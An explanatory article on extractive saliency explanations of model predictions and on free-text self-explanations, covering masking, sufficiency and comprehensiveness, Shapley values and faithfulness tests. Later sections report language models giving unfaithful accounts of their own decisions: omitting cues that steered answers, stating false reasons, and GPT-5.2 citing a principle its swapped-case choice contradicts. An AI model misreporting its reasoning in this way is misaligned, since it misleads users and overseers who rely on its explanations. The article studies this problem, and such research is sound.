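# Extractive saliency explanations of model predictions

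## What an extractive explanation is

An extractive explanation of a model's prediction is a part of the input that is presented as what mattered most to that prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) illustrates this with a beer review. The reviewer had expected a different sort of beer but found this one delicious, and describes its colour, carbonation and caramel aroma, giving it five stars for look and four for smell. If a model given only the text predicts five stars for look, the explanation is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", without the rest of the review.

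This kind of explanation does not give a reason why a ruby colour should lead to a five-star rating. It covers only this prediction on this review, so it does not show how the model rates beer in general.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) formalise the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. For an input x of n units, a selection is a binary mask h, a list of n zeros and ones with a one for each selected unit. For the beer review, h has six ones in a row and zeros everywhere else. The mask comes with the claim that the selected units were important to the model's decision. This claim makes the six words a statement about the model, which can be false, whereas without it they might just be a summary of what the reviewer thought of the colour.

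The units can be words, sentences, the pixels of an image, or the fields of a table, such as a patient's age in a medical record. The right choice depends on the input. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. The inputs average 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one dataset and 4,761 in another, which consists of full articles on clinical trials. Selecting whole sentences would be useless on the first, where a sentence is most of the input, but single words scattered across a trial report would be nearly unreadable. Coarse units also limit what an explanation can separate. If a reviewer praises the acting and criticizes the script in one sentence, a sentence-level selection has to include both or neither.

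### Where the idea came from

Human annotators highlighted text to train classifiers years before models highlighted text to explain their predictions. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) aimed to improve a classifier of movie reviews, not to explain it. They asked annotators to highlight the words that justified calling a review positive or negative. They then made several copies of each training review, each with one highlighted passage deleted, and required the classifier (a support vector machine, then a standard method) to classify each copy with less confidence than the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Nine years later, Lei and colleagues trained a model to select text from reviews without human highlights, using only the reviews and their ratings. The selection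 had to be short and sufficient by itself for nearly the same prediction as the full review.

Researchers kept the word "rationale" after this change but gave it a different meaning. For Zaidan and colleagues, a rationale was a person's reason for a label. In recent work, such as *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), it is the subset of the input responsible for a model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer "highlight" because "rationale" attributes human intent to the selection. Researchers have not settled on one term. Marasović, in *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, lists seven names for highlighted inputs, including saliency map, feature attribution and extractive rationale.

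### Scores and subsets

Some of those names cover both scores and selections. Many methods only give each unit a saliency score, a number for how strongly that unit influenced the prediction. These scores rank the units and are often drawn as a heat map. Selecting units takes a further step. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, describe the usual one, which is to keep only the units with the top k% of scores. One could instead keep the units above a score threshold, or the highest-scoring run of consecutive words. Each rule gives a different selection from the same scores, so whoever picks the rule partly determines the explanation.

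Scores and selections differ by more than a cut-off. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of inputs, and treat scores and subsets as two ways to summarise the effects of removal. Some summary is unavoidable because an input of n units has 2ⁿ possible subsets, which is more than 10⁴³ for a beer review of about 145 words, the average length in the data of Lei and colleagues. A list of scores reduces these effects to one number per word, whereas a selection is a claim about a group of words taken together, and the scores of the individual words may be a poor guide to the group.

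### Faithfulness and plausibility

A selection can be judged on its plausibility and its faithfulness. Most later work has adopted the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where NLP is natural language processing. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If a movie-review classifier has learned to rely on the director's name, selecting that name is faithful, but most readers will find it odd. They would find "a masterpiece" more convincing, though it would misinform them about how the model reached its prediction.

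Researchers often measure plausibility as overlap with the parts of the input that people marked, and faithfulness by hiding parts of the input and seeing how the prediction changes. DeYoung and colleagues did both with classifiers of their time. On movie reviews, they compared attention weights, which the network uses to combine its representations of the words, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input. Attention agreed better with the human marks, scoring 0.417 to LIME's 0.280 on a measure that reaches 1 when every marked word outranks every unmarked one. But removing LIME's top words lowered the classifier's probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention's top words. Attention was therefore more plausible but less faithful, at least by this test. On the datasets for fact-checking and for inference between sentence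 pairs, LIME did better on both counts.

Human highlights are an imprecise standard for judging an explanation because annotators disagree about what to mark. In the study by Zaidan and colleagues, one annotator highlighted about five passages per review and another more than eleven. The second annotator's highlights overlapped 80% of the first's, but the first's overlapped only 40% of the second's. Four passages that one annotator marked as support for a positive label were marked by another as support for a negative label. A sensible selection of words could therefore score badly against either annotator's highlights.

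For anyone who acts on explanations, faithfulness is the most important property, because an unfaithful explanation can look just like a faithful one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* calls a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, since a convincing account of the wrong process can lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. Nobody can directly observe the model's reasoning and compare it with the explanation, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions still vary across tasks and models and describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

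### Hiding the rest of the input

The common proxies all use the model's prediction on part of an input, but most models accept only complete inputs. For example, a classifier of patient records requires a number in the age field. Computing these proxies therefore requires choosing a method of masking, which means withholding the units outside (or inside) the selection from the model.

The obvious way to hide words in a text is to delete them. This was harmless for Zaidan and colleagues because their classifier recorded only which words occurred in a review. They expected problems with models that use grammar, since deletion can leave broken sentences, and suggested replacing each hidden word with a special mask token, which the model treats as an unknown word. For tables and images, hidden values are replaced with a fixed value, which can be zero, the field's average over the dataset, or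 grey for a pixel. Some image methods blur the hidden region, but Covert and colleagues point out that blurring does not remove large shapes such as mountains.

Sampling is the alternative to a fixed value. One fills the hidden units with values drawn from data, runs the model, repeats this many times and averages the predictions. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the general rule as

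f(x_S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

where x_S stands for the visible units, X_rest for random values in the hidden ones, and E for the average over those values. A fixed stand-in is the special case in which the draw always returns the same value. There are two main ways to draw. Marginal sampling ignores the visible units, and conditional sampling respects them. Take the record of a six-year-old patient with the employment field hidden. Marginal sampling will now and then fill in "retired", and the model's output on a retired six-year-old enters the average. Conditional sampling draws only from what is likely for a child of six.

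Covert and colleagues argue that conditional sampling is the only convention consistent with the axioms of probability. It is also the hardest to carry out, because it requires estimating how the hidden values depend on the visible ones. Lin and colleagues note that fixed values and marginal samples are common in practice because they are simple. I don't expect the disagreement to go away, so it is sensible for authors to state which convention they use.

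Choosing how to mask part of an input can be awkward with images. Zaidan and colleagues consider the digit 8, which differs from a 0 by the crossing of its lines. Painting the crossing white or black removes that evidence but also creates new features. Whatever the convention, masked inputs may look unlike anything in the training data. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) raises this problem for deleted words, and tests of faithfulness have to account for it.

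### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two measurements follow from masking. One keeps the selection and hides everything else, and the other hides the selection and keeps everything else. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) traces the first to Lei and colleagues and the second to a paper by Yu and others from 2019. DeYoung and colleagues gave them the form now in general use. Let y be the class that the model predicts for the full input x, and p the probability that the model assigns to it. Then

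sufficiency = p(y given x) − p(y given the selection alone)

comprehensiveness = p(y given x) − p(y given x without the selection).

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selection alone nearly reproduces the prediction. (The name is confusing, since a selection that is more sufficient in the ordinary sense scores lower.) A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction weakens sharply when the selection is removed.

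Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the words that supposedly drove its prediction, which is a reason to doubt the selection. Negative sufficiency means that the model gives its prediction a higher probability from the selection alone than from the full input, as can happen when the selection keeps the praise in a mixed review and leaves out the criticism. In the ERASER experiments, LIME's selections had an average sufficiency of −0.154 on a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

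Published figures need careful reading because the formulas vary between papers. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* uses the probability of the true class, where DeYoung and colleagues use that of the predicted class. The two are the same when the model is right. When it is wrong, the true-class version measures support for an answer the model did not give, which doesn't help explain the answer it did give. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) takes differences of log-probabilities and averages them over selections of several sizes, from one to five tokens in short inputs. Because it uses log-probabilities, its scores can exceed 1, the maximum for a difference of probabilities.

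### A worked example

In an invented example of how the two measures interact, a sentiment classifier receives the review "superb acting, brilliant script" and predicts "positive" with probability 0.95. The probability falls to 0.90 with "brilliant" hidden, 0.85 with "superb" hidden, and 0.30 with both hidden. Hiding the nouns doesn't change any of these probabilities.

| Selection | p(positive), selection alone | p(positive), selection hidden | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
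|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| brilliant | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| superb, brilliant | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 |
| acting, script | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0 |
| all four words | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 |

A selection can be enough for a prediction without being needed for it. "Superb" does very well on sufficiency because, with no other adjective visible, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.90, within 0.05 of the original. Its comprehensiveness is only 0.10 because "brilliant" is still visible when "superb" is hidden, and it keeps the probability high. Low comprehensiveness alone therefore doesn't show that a word has little effect on the prediction.

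So a person who sees "superb" highlighted may conclude that the word was enough for a positive prediction. But they would be wrong to conclude that the model would have predicted something else without it. The prediction changes only if both adjectives are hidden. The probability then falls to 0.30, which means the model predicts "negative" if there are only two classes. A word can also be necessary without being sufficient. In "not bad", hiding "not" turns faint praise into a complaint, so the word is needed, but "not" alone gives a classifier little evidence.

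The last row of the table also shows that neither measure penalises unnecessary words. Selecting the entire review gives exactly the same values as selecting only the two adjectives, and so would selecting the adjectives plus any two useless nouns. This is why Lei and colleagues had to require short selections separately.

Saliency scores for the same review give a less complete picture. The simplest score is the fall in probability from hiding a single word, which is 0.10 for "superb", 0.05 for "brilliant" and zero for the nouns. These scores add up to 0.15, but hiding both adjectives lowers the probability by 0.65. The Shapley value, a score from game theory that many explanation methods use, removes this discrepancy. It averages the gain in probability from revealing a word over all possible orders of revealing the words. Revealing "superb" adds 0.60 if it comes before "brilliant" and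 0.10 if it comes after, so its value is 0.35. The same calculation gives "brilliant" a value of 0.30, and the two values add up to 0.65.

But the Shapley values don't show the overlap between the words. They would be the same for a second classifier in which the adjectives contribute independently, with "superb" always adding 0.35 and "brilliant" always adding 0.30 to a base of 0.30. Yet hiding "superb" lowers the second classifier's output from 0.95 to 0.60, while the first classifier's output drops only to 0.85.

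## Choosing between selected inputs and a written explanation

For the invented review classifier, one sentence could state that either adjective alone is enough for a confident positive prediction, which a reader can't learn from the selection or the scores. A sentence like this is a free-text explanation, which can use words and facts that are not in the input. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) divides explanations into free text and extractive highlights. The usual way to get free text is now to ask a language model to explain its own answer, and researchers call the result a self-explanation.

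The model could just as easily write that the reviewer admired the acting and the script. That would be true of the review but a poor explanation of the prediction, because hiding the nouns did not change the prediction.

### A review and an inference

Highlighting the two adjectives in the review explains most of the prediction, because readers already know that "superb" is praise. The highlights omit only how the words combine.

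Highlights do worse when the answer depends on something unstated. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2021) gives an example from e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with explanations written by people. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In the first sentence, a child laughs in a swing while a woman stands behind her. The second is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The correct label is neutral, and the annotator's explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

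No selection of words can convey this reasoning. Highlighting "child", "woman", "mother" and "daughter" picks out the relevant words, but the reader still has to match "woman" with "mother", recall that women often look after other people's children, and notice that the first sentence never mentions a family tie. A reader who knows the right answer will do this easily and may assume the model reasoned the same way. The model might instead have predicted "neutral" because "young" appears only in the second sentence.

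A model can also choose between options based on something missing from the input. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had language models choose between films and explain which one they ruled out. One model rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. A selection of inputs could include the whole profile but not the missing date of death.

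Despite these limits, a selection cannot contain an invented fact, and anyone who can run the model can mask the selected words and see how the prediction changes. Free text offers neither safeguard. In a pilot by Rastogi with three models and 40 items, about 32% of the specific complaints that a profile lacked a fact were wrong because the profile did contain it. Readers can easily catch such errors by checking the input. It is much harder to catch a sentence that is true of the input but false of the model, because a written explanation need not reflect the model's computation.

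Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* that the tests used for saliency scores don't carry over to free text. A saliency score can be tested by hiding the word it belongs to, but a statement such as "woman does not imply mother" can't be hidden. They instead built a new input from the explanation and ran the model on it. In one case the model had predicted "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, the same model predicted entailment, which conflicted with its explanation. But this approach relies on explanations that follow templates. It worked for less than half of the e-SNLI examples, and they found no way to apply it to a dataset of commonsense questions.

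### Predicting from the explanation alone

Another way to tie an explanation to a prediction is to make the prediction depend on it. In the pipeline that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied, one model writes an explanation of the input, and a second model predicts the answer from the explanation without seeing the input. In earlier pipelines, the first model mostly selected parts of the input and passed those on instead. Selection suits information extraction, where the answer lies in some passage of the text. If a sentence in a trial report states that a drug lowered blood pressure, that sentence is enough to answer whether it did. People can often predict the answer correctly from the selected passage too.

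Reasoning tasks are different. One question in the commonsense dataset CoS-E asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The annotator wrote "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" to accompany the question, but the second model receives only this explanation and the three options, so it has to infer the question.

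Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy with T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the predictor receives different explanations. A "joint model" is a single model that produces the answer and the explanation together.

| Dataset | Human explanation and input | Human explanation only | Joint model's explanation only | Pipeline's explanation only |
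|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 98.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 | 89.1 |
| CoS-E, three options | 90.4 | 84.8 | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| CoS-E, five options | 80.8 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 45.5 |

Hiding the question lowers performance on CoS-E by 5 to 12 points, even with explanations written by people. On e-SNLI the drop is only 1 point, probably because the annotators were told to write explanations that made sense by themselves. So free text can be sufficient for a prediction if someone writes it for that purpose.

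The last two columns point to a second problem. A model that writes an explanation before there is an answer has to choose one implicitly, and it does this badly unless it was trained on the answers. Its explanations scored 8 or 9 points lower on CoS-E than those of the joint model. Even if the pipeline were accurate, it would guarantee only that the second model used the text. The first model would have made much of the decision while writing, and that part would remain unexplained.

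### Answers and explanations from one model

Most free-text explanations therefore come from joint models, whose design doesn't guarantee that the explanation is connected to the answer. A large network could learn to answer questions and to write good explanations as two unrelated skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of whether these skills are connected.

One test adds random noise to the numerical representations of the input words. If the answer and the explanation come from connected processes, they should break down at about the same amount of noise. For the hamburger question, the model kept answering "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to a noise variance of 15. At 20 it stopped giving a valid answer, and the explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger". In the other examples, answers and explanations also tended to fail together.

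The other test uses saliency scores. Wiegreffe and colleagues scored how much each word mattered to the answer, masked the top 10% to 30% of words and retrained the model. The explanations then gave less help to another model answering the same question, and the drop was larger than when random words were masked. Masking the words that mattered to the explanation also hurt the answers more than random masking did.

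Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. This seems right, because an explanation can depend on the same words as the answer and still misdescribe how the model used them. In the swing example, the answer and the explanation could both depend on "mother" while the explanation gives the wrong reason why the word mattered.

Human ratings don't help much in choosing between selected inputs and a written explanation. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirenius et al., 2022) compared a joint model with a model that only wrote explanations. The explanation-only model's output scored higher on validity, factual correctness and similarity to human explanations, but was no more useful to a classifier.

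### The insertion test

With larger language models, researchers began changing the input, for example by adding a cue to the prompt, and checking whether the explanation mentions the cue's influence. Turpin and others (2023) showed in this way that a model's step-by-step reasoning can leave out an influence that steered its answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that such experiments are becoming uninformative because newer models follow the cues less often, and a cue tests the explanation only if it changes the answer. The 2023 result is now best read as proof that such omissions can happen, not as an estimate of how often current models make them.

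Atanasova and colleagues test explanations by inserting a word into the input. If the prediction changes, they check whether the new explanation mentions the word. The test doesn't need a misleading cue. In one of their examples, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral" and explained, "Not all men are tall." When they changed "suit" to "blue suit", the prediction became "contradiction", which makes sense because the man's suit is black. But the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the word that changed the prediction.

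Atanasova and colleagues found at least one such failure for 31% to 59% of test inputs, depending on the dataset and the version of T5-Base. For each input, they tried up to 16 insertions from a trained editor and 16 random ones (an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb). They warn against reading the results as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. Trying more insertions would raise these percentages, which also makes scores from different papers hard to compare. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for instance, uses 20 insertions per input, written by a GPT model.

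An explanation can also pass the test every time by repeating the entire input, since it will then mention every inserted word. Later versions prevent this by including insertions that had no effect, which a good explanation should leave out. They compute the correlation, over a whole dataset, between whether an inserted word changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. Mentioning everything then scores zero, as does mentioning nothing.

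*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, July 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to explain their answers faithfully. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must say whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit. If the model answers "to be helpful" but switches to "to take credit" when the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly". The model earns a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions a word that changed its answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

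After training with random words, the correlation on test data was 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B, up from near zero. The paper also reports 0.664 and 0.607 for training with planted hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". It gives the same two values for a different exercise, in which the models only answered yes or no to whether the hint had changed their decision, so the random-word figures are safer to cite.

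Models trained on the yes-or-no exercise became fairly good at detecting which words had changed their decisions, with correlations of about 0.54 and 0.55 for random words. But their written explanations still tended to leave these words out, and often described them as having no effect. So a word's absence from an explanation doesn't prove that the model lacks information about its effect.

The trained explanations warrant caution, mainly because the reward concerns a single inserted word, so a model can receive it for an explanation that is wrong about everything else. Cheah and colleagues also recorded which words changed the original model's decisions and kept those labels throughout training, while the model kept changing. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. Training on random words transferred only weakly to planted hints in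 Llama (0.178) and did not transfer in Qwen. The explanations also became shorter.

### Predicting the model's next answer

In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on a similar input. This is closer to how people use explanations, and it tests the whole text rather than one word. They turned records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, into written descriptions. Each of 18 models answered a yes-or-no question about a record and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted that model's answer for another real record that differed in at most two fields. They did this for 7,000 pairs of records, once without the explanation and once with it.

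The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%. The measured gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the 18 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

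Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible text about heart disease would help to predict a diagnosis as well as the model's own explanation. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones.

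The paper takes this advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But explanations borrowed from other models still produced about 90% of the gain, which is as important. Perhaps the models use similar criteria, so an explanation written by one is nearly right about another. Or perhaps the text mostly serves as a reminder of how such cases are usually judged. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a related argument about using language models to explain human decisions. Text that helps to predict a choice may still be a rationalisation, so it should be compared with what a weaker system could write if told the choice. By that standard, the small advantage of a model's own explanations is better evidence of self-knowledge than the full gain of 11% to 37%.

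Some explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the next answer wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the large commercial ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved, though anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue. Explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes.

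In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They argue that a language model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer, and that asking for an explanation can change the answer. The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found is only weak evidence that models do have such access, because it is small.

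They also object to the tests because a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt, and removing a comma can change its answer. An inserted word might therefore change a decision for no reason that an explanation could state. This criticism of the insertion test is fair, but it applies less to the February study, which estimated the effect of randomness for two models. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of 77.8%, but the measured gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall must have another cause.

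Tests of free-text explanations don't give consistent results either. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found that two faithfulness measures can differ substantially in which self-explanations they favour.

On this evidence, a self-explanation is useful as a hypothesis about what would change the model's answer. Anyone relying on it for a particular decision should test it on that decision, because explanations that help on average can still be badly misleading in a particular case.

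### Testing a claim about something missing

If an explanation cites a missing fact, we can test it by supplying the fact. The model's stated reason for rejecting the film was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death to the profile and asked again, and the model switched to that film. It kept its original choice when he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, or when he added either sentence to the profile of a film the model hadn't mentioned. In this case, the stated reason seems to have been real.

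The results are mixed. With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four options per question, the named fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six options. The clearest finding was that even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the rejected option than to one the model hadn't mentioned. Part of the named fact's apparent effect may therefore come from adding any text to the rejected option. This is one study of small open models by a single author, but the method is easy to copy.

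### Written reasons that quote the input

Readers tend to prefer written explanations, but their preference is weak evidence of which form is more faithful. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared highlighted words with written explanations for a detector of fake reviews. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. But a language model had written them around the cues that ten interviewees use to judge reviews, so they were designed to match what people expect. The paper criticizes highlights for often showing statistical correlations instead of cues that people find meaningful, but users should know about those correlations if the detector relies on them.

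Highlights alone can still leave the reader to infer too much. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found that single passages extracted from human rights cases told lawyers very little about the outcome, although a set of passages together could be informative. A written sentence can explain how the passages connect. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) combines the two approaches by highlighting passages in a scientific article and attaching a short reason to each. Three expert reviewers rated 99% of the reasons for included passages as clear or highly clear, though a clear reason may still misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

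The risk with hybrids is that readers who trust the quotations will also trust the sentences around them. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model can omit parts of a faithful explanation or invent causes when putting it into words. They recommend a fixed output format and a verification step.

A program can do part of this verification by checking that each quotation appears in the input, then masking the quoted words to see whether the prediction changes. This is essential if the model chose the quotations itself, because a language model's own list of important words is also unverified. The connecting sentence needs a different test. Suppose an explanation of the swing example quotes "woman" and "mother" and adds that a woman with a child need not be its mother. One can rewrite the second sentence to say that a young woman is playing with a child, which removes the family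 tie. If the model's confidence in "neutral" stays the same, the explanation was at best incomplete. The prediction may also depend on the first sentence not saying that the woman is young or that she is playing.

| Question | Suitable form | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which words did the prediction depend on? | Selection | Mask the selected words, then mask everything else |
| Were both parts needed, or was either enough? | Free text, or a selection with the prediction for each part alone | Mask the parts separately and together |
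| Which background fact links the input to the answer? | Free text | Change the input so that the fact no longer applies |
| Did something missing decide the answer? | Free text | Add the missing fact, and separately an irrelevant sentence |
| How would the model treat a similar case? | Free text | Predict its answers with and without the explanation |
| Which passages of a long document mattered, and why? | Written reasons that quote the input | Match and mask the quotations, and test the connecting claims separately |

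## Turning saliency scores into a selection

The most common way to produce a selection is to choose the output to explain, score every unit's saliency for that output, and keep the top-ranked units. A different choice at any of these steps can change the selection, even if the model and the input stay the same.

### Choosing the output

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Saliency scores can explain either a logit or a probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a checklist for reporting saliency scores. One of its two worked examples explains the probability of default in a credit model, and the other explains the logit of the predicted class in an image classifier.

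This choice can determine which words are selected. Suppose a classifier sorts headlines into business, science, world news and sport, and receives "Chipmaker shares fall". All four logits start at 0. "Chipmaker" adds 3 to both business and science, "shares" adds 2 to business, and "fall" adds nothing. The model predicts business, with a logit of 5 and a probability of 0.87.

| Output to explain | Fall from hiding "chipmaker" | Fall from hiding "shares" | Best single word |
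|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of business | 3 | 2 | chipmaker |
| Probability of business | 0.16 | 0.39 | shares |
| Logit of business minus logit of science | 0 | 2 | shares |
| Logit of business minus logit of world news | 3 | 2 | chipmaker |

The last two rows use contrastive targets, which explain why the model predicted one class rather than another. "Chipmaker" is equally strong evidence for business and science, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The probability compares business with all the other classes at once. It favours "shares" here because science is the closest competitor.

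The right row depends on the reader. An editor who expected to find the story under science should see "shares", and one who expected world news should see "chipmaker". An explanation of a prediction with many possible classes should therefore name the alternative class it uses for comparison. With only two classes, the probability already reflects this comparison, because whatever lowers the probability of one class raises that of the other.

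### The main scores and their costs

In the table below, f is the chosen output and x is the input. A forward pass is one run of the model. A backward pass computes how fast the output changes with each part of the input, for all parts at once. Training a neural network uses the same computation.

| Score for unit i | What it measures | Cost for an input of n units |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | xᵢ multiplied by the rate at which f changes with xᵢ | One forward and one backward pass |
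| Integrated gradients | The same idea, averaged along a path from a baseline to x | One backward pass per step, often hundreds |
| Leave-one-out | f(x) − f(x without unit i) | n + 1 forward passes |
| LIME | The weight of unit i in a linear model fitted to f on masked copies | One forward pass per copy, often hundreds |
| Shapley value | The average gain from revealing unit i, over all orders of revealing | 2ⁿ forward passes, or hundreds to thousands with sampling |

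Gradient times input takes the least computation. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the method scores a word by multiplying each number by its gradient and adding up the products. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so the scores can miss the effect of larger ones. For example, suppose a model outputs a + b up to a ceiling of 1, and a = b = 1. Lowering either feature slightly leaves the output at 1, so both gradients and both scores are 0. Yet the output would fall to 0 if both features were lowered to 0.

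Integrated gradients corrects this by starting from a baseline input x′, such as an image blurred beyond recognition or a text whose words are all zero vectors. The score is

sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of a = b = 0, each gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so each feature scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the change in the output between the baseline and the input. This property is called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a finite number of steps; *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses 200 in its image example.

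Leave-one-out needs no access to the inside of the model. For a beer review of 145 words it takes 146 runs. LIME also works from the outside, but it masks many words at a time. It fits the weights w by minimising

Σ π(z) [f(z) − w₀ − Σ wᵢzᵢ]² + a penalty on large weights,

where z is a masked copy of the input, zᵢ is 1 if unit i is visible and 0 if not, and π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* gives a simpler version of this fit, a ridge regression (a linear fit that penalises the squares of the weights) in which every copy counts equally.

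The Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other units and v(S) is the model's output when only S is visible. The masking convention enters through v, so fixed stand-ins, marginal samples and conditional samples give different Shapley values for the same prediction. SHAP is the usual name for Shapley values used in this way.

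Calculating Shapley values exactly is feasible only for small inputs. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) could evaluate all 2⁷ = 128 subsets for records with seven fields. Records with twenty fields would have required about a million subsets, so they used KernelSHAP with 3,000 samples instead. KernelSHAP fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights chosen to approximate Shapley values. For short news texts, they found that 500 masked copies were enough, because more copies barely changed the scores.

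Attention weights require no extra computation because the model already produces them, but researchers dispute their use as scores, as in Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*. When the network applies a weight to a word's representation, that representation usually already contains information from neighbouring words. The weight also doesn't show whether later steps use the information or which class it favours. Multiplying each weight by its gradient partly addresses this last problem.

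### Three scores for one review

On the invented review "superb acting, brilliant script", leave-one-out gave "superb" 0.10 and "brilliant" 0.05, and Shapley values gave them 0.35 and 0.30.

LIME can produce either result or something in between, depending on π. Hiding "superb" lowers the model's output by 0.10 if "brilliant" is visible and by 0.60 if it isn't. Suppose the fit uses every combination of words once, has no penalty, and halves a copy's influence for each hidden word. Copies with "brilliant" visible then count twice as much as those without it, so the weight of "superb" is (2 × 0.10 + 0.60)/3, or 0.27. The weight of "brilliant" is 0.22. If all copies count equally, the weights are 0.35 and 0.30, the same as the Shapley values in this case. If copies with more than one hidden word have almost no influence, the weights approach those of leave-one-out.

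These scores all rank "superb" first and "brilliant" second, so they lead to the same selection despite their different sizes. On other inputs, the rankings can differ enough to change the selection.

### Why the top k units may be a poor set

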